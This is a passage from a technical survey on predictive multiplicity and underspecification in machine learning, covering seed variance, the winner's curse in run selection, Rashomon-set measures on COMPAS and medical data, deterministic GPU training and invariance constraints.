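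These thresholds are probably too strict for large studies. The one-point figure comes from experiments with 16 to 188 test cases, where much of the spread between seeds may be test-set noise. Jordan's formula gives a variation of 3.3 points between runs for a calibrated classifier with 20% error on 91 cases, even if every run is equally good. The comparison is rough because the medical experiments measured AUC and overlap with reference outlines rather than error rate, but the threshold calculation may count the same noise twice. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that they may overestimate the problem for larger test sets, although they still expect substantial variation within subgroups of patients.

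Averaging over runs is safer than comparing single runs, but researchers still need a rule for deciding whether method A is better than method B. Bouthillier and colleagues propose estimating how often a run of A beats a run of B, and accepting A only if that share is clearly above half and could plausibly reach 75%. In their simulations, this rule wrongly accepted a method about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of real improvements. Comparing single runs led to about 10% false acceptances and missed about 75% of real improvements.

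### The pipeline and the chosen run

All these methods describe what a pipeline tends to produce. The 50 ResNet-50 models had a standard deviation of 2.4 points on pixelated images, so the standard error of their mean was about 0.34 points. An individual model can still be five points below that mean. Training 200 models would halve the standard error but would not reduce the variation between individual models. Bouthillier and colleagues exclude the case in which someone is handed a finished model, because only the test data can then vary. To find out which of two finished products is more accurate on its patients, a hospital should test both on the same cases and leave out the seed terms in Sanchez and colleagues' formula.

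Developers rarely release a run at random. They tend to pick the one with the best score, and that score is then too high on average, an effect that statisticians call the winner's curse. Let τ be the true standard deviation between runs, s the standard deviation of the test noise, and σ² = τ² + s². If scores are normal, the best of K runs exceeds the average by κσ, where κ is about 1.54 for ten runs and 2.51 for a hundred. Only a share τ²/σ² of this lead is real, so the winning score overstates the model's true performance by

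(1 − τ²/σ²) × κσ.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives this result for choosing among proposed changes to a language model, and the same algebra applies to seeds. The following values use Jordan's estimates of τ and σ and assume a choice among ten runs.

| Model | Apparent gain from picking the best (points) | Real gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network, fully trained | 0.23 | 0.01 |
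| Smaller BERT, fine-tuned | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Larger BERT, fine-tuned | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The figures for the larger BERT are the least exact, because its accuracy varied by more than 15 points and was probably not normally distributed. They still show why advice on choosing seeds conflicts. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) treats the seed as a setting that developers can safely tune on validation data, whereas *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* considers choosing the most robust seed unsound. Selection is worthwhile if runs really differ, as they did for the larger BERT and the digit classifiers, and mostly wasted effort if they do not. Either way, developers should report the chosen model's score on fresh data. If they have none, they can use the correction in Zrnic and Fithian's *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), which gives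 valid confidence intervals for the chosen model's score.

Under distribution shift, selecting the best of several seeds can bring a real gain, but perhaps only for the condition that the developers test. Picking the ResNet-18 that was best on sketches would have barely improved accuracy on ObjectNet.

Reporting the best seed instead of the average biases results upward, and the bias grows with the number of seeds tried. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured this bias on 1,965 data sets. For random forests, which combine many randomised decision trees, it raised AUC by 0.012 with five seeds and by 0.026 with a hundred. Logistic regression gave the same result with every seed, so its bias was zero.

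Researchers can also select a seed without meaning to. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) points out that repeatedly adjusting a model amounts to searching for a lucky run, and that reviewers then favour the papers with the highest scores. A published score may therefore be the best of many even if the researchers never compared seeds.

### What large models make unaffordable

Developers of large language models can seldom afford enough runs for any of these methods. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* calculates that it would have needed about 11 seeds per method to reliably detect its largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. Its budget allowed for neither, even though the work involved only fine-tuning. Madaan and colleagues pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights each, using 2.1 trillion tokens in total. Fifty-nine such models would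 have required more than 12 trillion tokens, and they would still be far smaller than the largest models in use.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much a benchmark score fluctuates over the last few checkpoints, or saved copies, of a single run, which takes less compute than training with several seeds. This can show that a small difference between two benchmark scores is unreliable. It is much weaker evidence about how another run would behave, because the checkpoints share the same starting weights and nearly all of their training. They would probably all lie in the same basin, whereas separately fine-tuned copies of BERT could end in different ones.

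The spread between runs that developers measure on a smaller model or an earlier version may not apply to the current one. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) reports that, in networks that estimate their own uncertainty, variance between runs can jump at particular training set sizes rather than fall steadily as the set grows. A single run may therefore become a less reliable guide after developers add data.

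## Searches for equally accurate models that disagree

Retraining reaches only part of the near-optimal set, so researchers also search the set directly for the models that disagree most.

### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx and colleagues define two measures relative to a baseline, the model developers would normally release. Ambiguity is the share of inputs for which at least one near-optimal model gives a different prediction from the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if developers replaced the baseline with a single near-optimal model.

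Suppose a lender has three models and five past applicants, where "+" means that the applicant repaid.

| Applicant | Outcome | Baseline | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | − | + | + |
| B | + | + | − | + |
| C | − | − | − | + |
| D | − | − | − | − |
| E | + | + | + | + |

Each model misclassifies one applicant, so all three have an error of 20%. Model 1 differs from the baseline on A and B, and Model 2 differs from it on A and C. Three of the five applicants (A, B and C) get a different prediction from at least one of these two models, so the ambiguity is 3/5, or 60%. Neither model changes more than two predictions, so the discrepancy is 2/5, or 40%.

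The bound on disagreement between two accurate models also limits discrepancy, which cannot exceed twice the baseline's error plus the tolerance. The lender's models reach that limit, but ambiguity can exceed it. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) gives an example with 1,000 inputs and a tolerance that allows one error. Suppose the baseline is always right and the model class is flexible enough to contain, for each input, a model that errs only on that input. Ambiguity is then 100%, but each of these models changes just one of the baseline's predictions, so discrepancy is only 0.1%. High ambiguity therefore doesn't mean that two typical models disagree often.

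Ambiguity is relevant to a rejected applicant who wants to know whether an equally good model would have approved the loan. A bank that plans to replace its model can use discrepancy, which gives the upper limit on how many decisions could change at once.

### Exact searches of linear classifiers and small trees

For linear classifiers, Marx and colleagues calculate both measures with mixed-integer programming, a type of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. To find the discrepancy, they give each training example a variable that equals 1 if a new classifier agrees with the baseline and 0 otherwise. A solver then looks for the classifier with the lowest total within the error limit.

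Computing ambiguity requires a separate search for each example. The solver finds the most accurate linear classifier whose prediction on that example differs from the baseline's. The example counts towards ambiguity if that classifier's error is within the tolerance. The searches do not depend on the tolerance, so one set of searches gives the ambiguity for every tolerance. If the solver runs out of time, it still returns upper and lower bounds.

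The researchers applied this method to eight data sets about rearrest and failure to appear in court. With a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. One data set covers defendants whom US courts had assessed with COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. On that data set, the best linear classifier for predicting rearrest had a training error of 32.7%. Models within one percentage point of that error gave an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of 17%.

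On held-out data, the baseline had an error of 33.4%. The classifier that disagreed with it most had an error of 34.5% and made a different prediction on 15.1% of cases. With roughly 1,080 test cases, the standard error of the difference between two such models is about 1.2 points, so the test gave little reason to prefer either one.

Disagreement between models can affect some groups more than others. In a second COMPAS data set, about violent crime, near-optimal models gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants. Adding a fairness criterion may still leave many models to choose from. For the first data set, Marx and colleagues looked for near-optimal models with the smallest gap in accuracy between African-Americans and other groups, and found 102 within 1% of the best on this criterion.

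Researchers can also list every near-optimal model in some classes. A decision tree reaches its prediction through a series of questions. If these are yes-or-no questions, the number of possible trees is finite, but ten yes-or-no features and at most four levels of questions already allow more than 9.3 × 10²⁰ trees. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that avoids examining most of them by building the trees in stages. It scores a tree by its error plus a small penalty for each leaf, an end point where the tree makes a prediction. If the finished leaves of a partial tree already push its score over the limit for near-optimal trees, every completion of that tree will also exceed the limit, so the algorithm discards them all together.

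The resulting list can still be too long to store. On COMPAS data, with a small leaf penalty and a limit 15% above the best score, it contained 10¹² trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes a method that lists trees from best to worst, so a user can stop after a chosen number.

### Risk scores and Rashomon capacity

Many models return a probability, and two such models can disagree about the same case even when their yes-or-no decisions match. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, construct two classifiers with almost equal loss and identical yes-or-no predictions. The two classifiers put the risk for one case at 9.3% and 40.0%.

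They extend ambiguity and discrepancy by counting a prediction as changed only if the risk moves by at least a chosen amount. To calculate ambiguity, they refit the model for each person while forcing that person's risk towards a series of target values, and keep the models whose loss stays within the tolerance. The person's viable prediction range runs from the lowest to the highest risk these models give. The following results use a loss tolerance of 0.01 and count changes of at least 20 percentage points.

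| Prediction task | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Sleep apnoea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest (COMPAS) | 51.4% | 5.4% |

The apnoea result resembles Hsu and Calmon's extreme example. For almost any patient, some near-optimal model could substantially change the predicted risk, but no single model does so for more than 1.2% of patients.

For rearrest, ambiguity was 98% among Hispanic people, 49% among white people and 39% among African-Americans. Marx and colleagues found a different ordering for violent crime, so developers cannot assume that the same group is always most affected. Ambiguity may be especially high for small groups. In simulated data, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found much higher ambiguity for a minority outnumbered ten to one than for the majority.

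Hsu and Calmon propose a measure that needs no threshold for what counts as a change. For one input, let pⱼ be the probabilities that near-optimal model j gives to the possible classes. Let wⱼ be weights on the models that sum to 1, and let q be a single compromise set of probabilities. They calculate

C = max over w of [ min over q of Σ wⱼ × KL(pⱼ‖q) ],

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with logarithms to base 2. The minimum finds the compromise closest to the models' outputs, and the maximum finds the weights that make even this compromise a poor fit. The Rashomon capacity is 2 to the power of C. It equals 1 if all the models give the same probabilities, and equals the number of classes if, for every class, some model is certain that it is the right one. In information theory, C is the capacity of a communication channel. Here it is the most information, in bits, that the predicted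 class could carry about which model produced it.

Suppose two models give an event probabilities of 49% and 51%. Their Rashomon capacity is only about 1.0002, because they hardly differ. If developers round the outputs to "no" and "yes", the capacity rises to 2. Hsu and Calmon therefore recommend reporting multiplicity for both scores and decisions. The scale is unintuitive at first, since two models that give probabilities of 10% and 85% have a capacity of only about 1.37.

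Hsu and Calmon also prove that the capacity for any one input can be computed from no more models than there are classes, however large the near-optimal set is. With two classes, the models that give one class its lowest and highest probabilities are enough. A developer can look for such models by starting with a trained network and adjusting its weights to raise one class's probability on that input until the loss reaches the limit. On the four data sets Hsu and Calmon tested, this search found more disagreement than training 100 networks from different seeds.

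### Estimates from small sets of models

Nobody can search all the near-optimal weight settings of a deep network. The weights vary continuously, so the set is usually infinite, and Hsu and Calmon note that the number of local minima can grow exponentially with the number of weights. The shortcut for searching trees doesn't work for networks, because a finished leaf makes the same errors whatever the rest of the tree looks like, while a network's later weights can change the effect of the earlier ones on every input. Researchers can therefore examine only a small part of the set, so their estimates of ambiguity and discrepancy are lower bounds.

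These lower bounds can be far below the true values. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 linear classifiers on the COMPAS rearrest data, varying only the penalties on large weights, they found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, compared with 44% and 17% from their exact search. They conclude that such a collection can reveal multiplicity but cannot rule it out.

A more varied collection of models can reveal much more disagreement. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, trained decision trees with different settings, seeds and samples of the training data. On COMPAS data, 500 near-optimal trees gave an ambiguity of 48%, compared with 52% for a complete list of more than two million trees.

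Varying the training data was particularly important. In a simulation where half of the cases had essentially random labels, training 10,000 trees on the same sample greatly underestimated the disagreement between models. Training 200 trees on random resamples of that data gave nearly correct estimates for all but the most evenly split cases. The comparison with a complete list covers only small decision trees, so it does not show that 500 models would be enough for a deep network. It does suggest that developers who can train only a few extra models should resample the data as well as change the seed.

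Ambiguity has another weakness when the collection is large, because a single disagreeing model can make a case ambiguous. If each of 100 models independently had a 1% chance of disagreeing with the rest on an image, the image would count as ambiguous 63% of the time. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore also report a conflict ratio for each case, the share of models on the less popular side. It ranges from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. Calculating the ratio doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a hospital could do it for new patients, including patients unlike those in the training data. A ratio of zero is only weak reassurance, since the collection may lack a model that would disagree. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend human oversight for cases with high ratios. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin,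 2026) proposes ways to correct the models so that they conflict less often.

### Worst cases and typical models

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* found much milder disagreement in a study of RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. The researchers found 78 simple scoring systems that add up whole-number points for each risk factor and had near-optimal performance on the training data. They tested these models on 1,881 prison releases from 2019. Two randomly chosen models agreed on 91% of cases on average, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%.

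The study also derives the lowest average agreement that is possible for K models with average error e. If r models are wrong about a case, r × (K − r) pairs disagree on it. Agreement is lowest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over the cases, and for large K it is then about

1 − 2e(1 − e).

The study's scoring systems had a test error of roughly 35% before it added fairness criteria. If 78 models have that average error, pairs of them must agree on at least about 54% of people on average. Actual agreement was much higher because the models tended to make the same mistakes. They disagreed mainly about people whose scores were close to the cut-off.

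The contrast with the earlier COMPAS result is smaller than it first appears. If all the models agreed on nearly 70% of cases, the ambiguity was just over 30%, not far from the earlier 44%. The 91% is an average over pairs of models, whereas the 17% discrepancy is for the single most different model. The Catalan researchers also searched for models with similar error rates across groups, not for models that disagreed. They stopped each search at a time limit and kept at most ten models from each of ten starting points. A search for disagreement would probably have found more of it.

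The Catalan figures are nevertheless more useful to an agency choosing among models it would deploy. All 78 Catalan models had to meet requirements that the COMPAS models did not, such as never lowering a person's score because of an additional risk factor. The paper suggests these requirements may have reduced disagreement by excluding some models.

Models can disagree strongly even without a search for the ones that disagree most. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) trained 101 random forests on resampled COMPAS data, and the forests split about evenly on about 20% of the predictions.

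Image classifiers also disagree. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* trained pools of 100 networks, varying the starting weights, the data order, the dropout (random switching-off of units during training) or all three. Ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10, where the networks were about 86% accurate, but was typically below 20% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images on which they were about 93% accurate. With 100 models, much of this ambiguity may come from images on which a single model disagrees with the rest.

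The number of near-optimal models was a poor predictor of how much they disagreed. On tabular data, changing the starting weights often left fewer networks within the tolerance than changing the data order or dropout did, but those networks disagreed with each other more.

### Same prediction, different features

The weights of a linear classifier show which features it relies on. The COMPAS baseline had a weight of −0.2 on whether the charge was a misdemeanour, compared with −7.5 in the near-optimal classifier that disagreed with it most. The 78 Catalan scoring systems also had widely varying weights, even though their predictions mostly matched.

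When researchers can list all the near-optimal models in a class, they can calculate the lowest and highest importance of a feature across those models. Xin and colleagues do this for decision trees. If even the lowest value is high, every near-optimal tree relies on the feature.

Deep networks require indirect methods, so the stochasticity study used four attribution methods, which estimate how much each input feature contributed to an output. For pairs of networks that gave the same answer, the researchers measured how much their most important features overlapped. Changing the starting weights generally reduced the overlap more than changing the data order or dropout, most clearly on tabular data. On images, a larger tolerance hardly changed the overlap.

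This suggests that the networks reached the same answers in different ways, but attribution methods can give conflicting results even for a single network. A more direct test would change a feature that only one network appears to use and check whether only that network's output changes.

### Choice of tolerance

All these figures depend on the tolerance. A larger tolerance admits more models, so ambiguity and discrepancy can rise but not fall. In the analysis in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), the number of near-optimal models for a data set of size N is B to the power of N, where B rises from 1 to 2 as the tolerance increases. For N = 1,000, B = 1.01 gives about 21,000 models, while B = 1.1 gives more than 10⁴¹.

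*Predictive Multiplicity in Survival Models* (2025) gives a practical example with models for scheduling machine maintenance. On one of its four data sets, a tolerance of 0.01 left only one model, so no disagreement was possible. On another, ambiguity and discrepancy reached 100% at the same tolerance under some definitions of a changed prediction. Raising the tolerance to 0.05 increased both measures on the other three data sets.

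Papers also define tolerance differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Marx and colleagues allow one percentage point more error than the baseline. Xin and colleagues multiply the best score by a factor. If the best score is 0.30, their 15% tolerance allows an increase of 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points of error if the number of leaves stays the same.

Hsu and Calmon point out that a tolerance based on a confidence interval, as Marx and colleagues recommend, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of test examples. With an error rate of 33%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 0.15 for 100,000. More test data can therefore rule out some competing models, but not those that are equally accurate on P.

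The purpose of the search can justify a different tolerance for lost accuracy. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* advises companies looking for a less discriminatory model to choose the largest tolerance they can accept, but warns that random sampling may then return a model that loses that much accuracy. A hospital might reasonably refuse to give up even half a point of accuracy.

Developers can report ambiguity and discrepancy over a range of tolerances, as Marx and colleagues do, instead of relying on one. In the stochasticity study, ambiguity on CIFAR-10 levelled off at moderate tolerances, so the exact choice above that point made little difference. If either measure changes sharply near the chosen tolerance, a single figure reflects that choice as much as it reflects the models.

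## Experiments on exactly reproducible training

Developers can eliminate the variation between repeated runs by making training exactly reproducible, so that the same data, code and seed produce the same weights, bit for bit. Fixing the seed alone is not enough to achieve this, and exact reproducibility does not shrink the set of near-optimal models.

### Why runs with the same seed differ

Computers store a network's numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 32-bit numbers. Adding 10⁻⁶ to 10⁸ and then subtracting 10⁸ gives 0, because rounding removes the small number. Subtracting 10⁸ from 10⁸ and then adding 10⁻⁶ gives the correct answer, 10⁻⁶. A graphics processor (GPU) divides a long sum among many units that work in parallel. In the usual fast method, each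 unit adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on timing and can change from run to run.

Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 five times with identical starting weights and data order. On CPUs, all five models made the same predictions. On GPUs, the weights diverged within 100 steps, and pairs of finished models disagreed on an average of 3.7% of test images. When the starting weights and data order also varied, they disagreed on about 8%.

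Bitwise-reproducible training therefore has to fix the order of every addition as well as the seed. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists other details that can change the bits: the precision of partial sums, whether the hardware merges a multiplication and an addition into one step, and when it rounds the result. These details can differ between software versions and GPU models, so developers usually have to keep both unchanged.

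### Changing one weight by one bit

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured how much each source of randomness contributes. They studied four sources in a 14-layer network trained on CIFAR-10: the starting weights, the data order, the random alterations to training images, and cuDNN, a library of GPU operations. Developers can't seed cuDNN, but they can turn off its nondeterminism, which reduces speed by about 15%. For each source, Summers and Dinneen trained 100 models in which only that source varied.

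Two models disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of test images when a single source of nondeterminism varied, regardless of which one, and on 10.7% when all four varied. Nondeterminism in cuDNN produced as much disagreement as new starting weights, even though in one test it had changed the output of a single operation by only 0.003%.

Summers and Dinneen then looked for the smallest change that would have this effect. They picked one weight in the first layer at random and moved it to the next number the computer can represent, for instance from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one pair of runs, accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. Both models eventually reached about 90% accuracy. Across 100 runs that each changed one bit, the disagreement rate was 10.6%.

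The result also held for a small language model and for a larger image classifier trained on ImageNet, where one-bit changes produced 20.6% disagreement and all sources together produced 20.7%. On handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify, the figures were 0.30% and 0.56%. Any change to the weights, however small, seems to set off the same growth in differences between models, which explains why the effects of several sources are not additive.

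The effect of a small change also depends on the length of training. Jordan's replication in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* found that, in short runs, slightly changing one weight caused disagreement on 7.0% to 7.5% of images, compared with about 8.5% for entirely different seeds. The gap almost vanished in long runs. Training length may be one reason why Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that GPU nondeterminism caused only about half the usual disagreement, although their network and settings also differed from those of Summers and Dinneen.

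### When training is most sensitive

Summers and Dinneen also tested when in training the randomness has its effect. They trained models identically for a chosen number of passes, then let one source of randomness vary for the rest of training. Accuracy varied between models almost as much when the randomness began after 50 of the 500 passes as when it was present from the start. Starting it later reduced the variation only gradually.

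Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that sensitivity drops much sooner. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 up to a chosen moment, copied it, disturbed one copy once, and trained both copies with exactly the same random choices. They then measured the loss barrier between the final weights θ and θ′:

barrier = max over α of [ L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′) ],

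where L is the training loss and α runs from 0 to 1. This is the largest rise in loss on the straight line between the two models, compared with the weighted average of their own losses. A high barrier means that they lie in different basins.

At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to create a barrier. After 0.5% of training, the same disturbances had much smaller effects. Halfway through, a disturbance had to be about 10% as large as the starting weights to create any barrier. Reordering the neurons of one network to match the other did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the two networks had learned different functions rather than the same function with their neurons in a different order.

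The two studies disturbed training in different ways. When Summers and Dinneen switched on randomness after 50 passes, it continued for the remaining 450. Kwok and colleagues made one change and kept everything else identical, so no further randomness added to the effect of a late disturbance.

They also measured different outcomes. Kwok and colleagues note that two networks with no barrier between them can still perform differently on individual examples. Such differences can produce the variation in accuracy that Summers and Dinneen measured. With 10.6% disagreement on 10,000 test images, Jordan's formula for test-set noise gives a standard deviation of up to 0.23 points even if all the models have the same true accuracy. The observed values were between 0.21 and 0.26. Summers and Dinneen's measure could therefore stay high long after training had settled into one basin.

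The choice of measure probably explains much of the conflict. Earlier studies that Kwok and colleagues cite used continuing randomness, as Summers and Dinneen did, but measured barriers and found that training became stable after the first few passes. Jordan made a single change and measured disagreement between predictions, which was greater when the change came earlier. The evidence consistently shows that early disturbances matter most. But a developer who wants identical predictions has to keep training deterministic to the end, because a late disturbance can change individual answers without moving the model to another basin.

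Starting from a pretrained model does not reliably solve the problem. Fine-tuning was generally more stable than training from scratch in the image experiments, but for BERT on one language task, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the highest barriers.

### Reproducibility and specification

A training pipeline can be written as

w = A(D, s, h),

where w is the final weights, D is the data, s is the seed and h is the hardware and software. Without determinism, the same D, s and h can give different weights. Determinism makes A a true function, so they always give the same w. It adds no requirement about how w should behave on inputs that the held-out test does not cover.

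If D'Amour and colleagues had made their ResNet-50 training deterministic and run it 50 times with one seed, they would have obtained 50 copies of one model, and the standard deviation on pixelated images would have been zero instead of 2.4 points. That model could still have been the worst of the original 50, because the choice of seed is arbitrary and repeating it gives no reason to prefer the resulting model.

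Small changes to s, h or D can also select a different model. According to Yang and colleagues, the training library PyTorch guarantees determinism only within one release on one platform. They add that a GPU driver sometimes does the last step of compiling a program into machine code, so a driver update can change the bits even if the program stays the same. The one-bit experiment suggests that such a change early in training could change the model as much as a new seed would.

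A single training example can have the same effect. In *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, Black and Fredrikson (2021) trained models to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They controlled every source of randomness, including GPU operations, and compared models trained with and without one randomly chosen individual, repeating this for 25 individuals. Across data sets that differed by one image, 12% of predictions changed, while accuracy changed by less than 2%. In one case, the model's confidence that two other people matched was 0.84 with one person's photograph in the training data and 0.07 without it. Correcting a single label would probably have a similar effect, so a hospital that fixes one error and retrains should treat the result as a new model.

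Thorough testing may make the choice of seed unimportant, which is a good reason to test the chosen model, but this doesn't depend on deterministic training. A developer can preserve the tested model by storing its weights, which takes much less work than making its training reproducible.

Training can also be stable without special engineering. Training a linear classifier with the standard loss is a convex problem, so a run cannot get stuck in an inferior local minimum. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in the starting weights of linear models, no test prediction changed. Adding a single hidden layer brought the instability back.

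The earlier example with two identical features shows why this stability is little comfort. Suppose that y has a mean square of 1 and that training minimises

(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²),

where the second term is a small penalty on large weights. With λ = 0.01, the only minimum is at w₁ = w₂ = 1/(2 + λ), or about 0.498, and every successful run ends there. The weights (1, 0) fit the data slightly better, but they respond twice as strongly when x₁ changes alone. The penalty selected the first model, while the data left the choice open. If the developer made the penalty on w₂ 100 times as large, every run would end near (0.98, 0.01) instead.

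The same happens with real data. Rerunning the COMPAS baseline would not reveal the conflicting linear classifiers that Marx and colleagues found by searching. They point out that a developer could use such classifiers to produce conflicting explanations for the disputed predictions. The linear genetic predictors also differed because researchers chose different markers, without any instability in training.

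### Audit and debugging

Reproducibility is still valuable for other reasons. If the loss spikes during a long run and the run is deterministic, engineers can replay it to look for the numerical cause. They can also change one thing at a time and attribute the whole difference in results to that change. Black and Fredrikson relied on this when they measured the influence of one individual.

The strongest case for reproducibility is that it lets people verify where a model's weights came from. Software developers use reproducible builds, in which anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets an identical program file and can therefore detect tampering. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) proposes the same standard for AI, arguing that nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it. For a certified model, an exact rebuild would show that the released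 weights came from the declared data and code. It would not show that the data were sound, because the rebuild would also reproduce any trigger an attacker had planted in them.

When exact reproduction isn't feasible, Hatta suggests that developers declare a numerical tolerance and a statistical test. A useful tolerance would be hard to choose, because a single rounding difference early in training may make an honest rebuild disagree with the original as much as a model trained from another seed would. An auditor whose GPUs differ from the developer's can't just compare weights, because even an honest repeat may not produce the same ones. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) proposes that the developer supply extra information that the auditor can use to remove the effect of the hardware.

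### Deterministic training of large models in 2026

Reusing the seed did little to make separately pretrained language models refuse the same prompts, because numerical differences between the runs remained. Several developers now have the tools to remove those differences. Qiang and colleagues, some of them at ByteDance, describe deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry.

Making training deterministic often slows the backward pass of attention the most. This step calculates how to adjust the weights that relate tokens to one another. In FlashAttention-3, a widely used implementation, fixing the order of addition reduced the speed of this step by up to 37.9%, largely because units had to wait their turn to add to the total. Qiang and colleagues rearranged the work so that units needed the same total at different times, which made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times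 as fast as before. Most other operations in a transformer lose little speed when made deterministic.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese language models, describes deterministic operations for all of training. Each GPU unit writes its part of the attention calculation to a separate buffer, and a later step adds the buffers in a fixed order. The developers also replaced NVIDIA's standard matrix library with their own. They report that the overall overhead is minimal and that their matrix multiplication is at least as fast as a common nondeterministic method in most major scenarios.

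The DeepSeek system is also batch-invariant, so the output for a token is the same to the last bit wherever the token appears in a batch. Ordinary systems may add numbers in a different order when they process more requests together, so one fixed set of weights can give different answers to the same question. Yang and colleagues cite measurements on a model with 7 billion weights, where changing the batch size and the number and type of GPUs moved accuracy by up to nine percentage points. Anyone who certifies such a model needs to record how it will run as well as its weights.

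Exact agreement also matters in reinforcement learning, where one program generates answers and another calculates how to update the model. Rounding can make the two programs assign different probabilities to the same token. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes operations that make them agree bit for bit, even if they split the model across different numbers of GPUs. *Detent* (2026) lists three other systems with bitwise agreement between the two programs.

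These tools make an exact rebuild technically possible under fixed conditions, but it still means paying for a second training run. Hatta considers it unrealistic to require this of most organisations at the trillion-parameter scale, and suggests starting with small models and letting outside auditors rebuild only parts of a large run. With a deterministic pipeline, an auditor could start from one saved checkpoint, repeat the next few thousand steps, and check that the result matches the following checkpoint exactly.

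## Trials of invariances, data augmentation and domain constraints

Deterministic training does not shrink the set of near-optimal models. Developers can shrink it by adding requirements that ordinary training does not impose. D'Amour and colleagues call for flexible ways to do this, tailored to each application. Developers can build the requirements into the architecture, the training data or the loss, or impose them as hard limits on what the model may compute.

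### How a requirement removes models

A developer may know that the right answer should stay the same under a transformation T, such as rotating a photograph of a skin lesion. One option is an invariant architecture, which gives the same output for x and Tx whatever its weights are, so the model class contains no function that violates the symmetry. Equivariant architectures are more general, since their output can change with the input in a corresponding way. For example, a predicted tumour outline rotates when the scan does.

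Data augmentation leaves the model class alone and adds transformed copies of the training examples with the same labels. Models that violate the symmetry then tend to make more training errors. A consistency penalty instead adds a term to the ordinary loss L:

L(f) + λ × E[(f(x) − f(Tx))²].

Here E is the average over training inputs and random choices of T, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty does not depend on the correct answer, so developers can also calculate it on unlabelled inputs.

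Other requirements come from knowledge of the subject. A monotonic constraint lets a model's output move in only one direction as a feature rises. For example, it can ensure that a more advanced cancer never raises the predicted chance of survival. Scientific laws and measurements can also narrow the choice, as a clinical measurement of the infectious period would for the epidemic model.

In the earlier model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where both features equal y in training, any weights that sum to 1 fit perfectly. If the developer knows that increasing either feature never lowers y, the constraint w₁, w₂ ≥ 0 excludes (10, −9) but keeps (1, 0), (0, 1) and all the weights between them. Depending on which of these weights the model uses, a one-unit rise in x₁ alone raises the prediction by anything from 0 to 1.

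A consistency penalty can remove the remaining ambiguity if the developer also knows that x₂ is irrelevant. Let T add random noise with mean 0 and variance s² to x₂. If y has a mean square of 1, the objective becomes

(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + λs²w₂².

The two terms are both zero only at (1, 0), so any positive λ makes that model the only minimizer, without reducing accuracy on P. Augmentation with the same noise gives the same objective with λ = 1, because the noise adds s²w₂² to the squared error.

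A training run may not reach the minimum even when it is unique. With small steps, gradient descent shrinks the error of fit at a rate of 4, but afterwards w₂ shrinks at a rate of only about λs². If λs² = 0.01, w₂ shrinks about 400 times more slowly than the error did. If a run stops when the loss looks flat, its final weights can still depend on its starting weights.

The strength of the penalty matters more if the unwanted feature carries extra information. Suppose x₂ still equals y exactly, but x₁ now contains noise with variance 0.04. Ordinary training relies entirely on x₂. With λs² = 0.04, the best weights are (0.49, 0.49). With λs² = 1, they are about (0.93, 0.04), and the mean squared error on P rises from zero to 0.036. The reliance on x₂ is a structural failure, so the developer has to give up some accuracy on P to remove it.

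Shrinking the near-optimal set can increase some measures of multiplicity. Ganesh and colleagues sort the published measures by whether they can rise when the set shrinks, and average disagreement is one that can. For example, if eight of ten models call a loan applicant safe and two do not, 36% of pairs conflict. If a constraint removes six of the eight, 67% of the remaining pairs conflict.

### Built-in symmetry and augmentation

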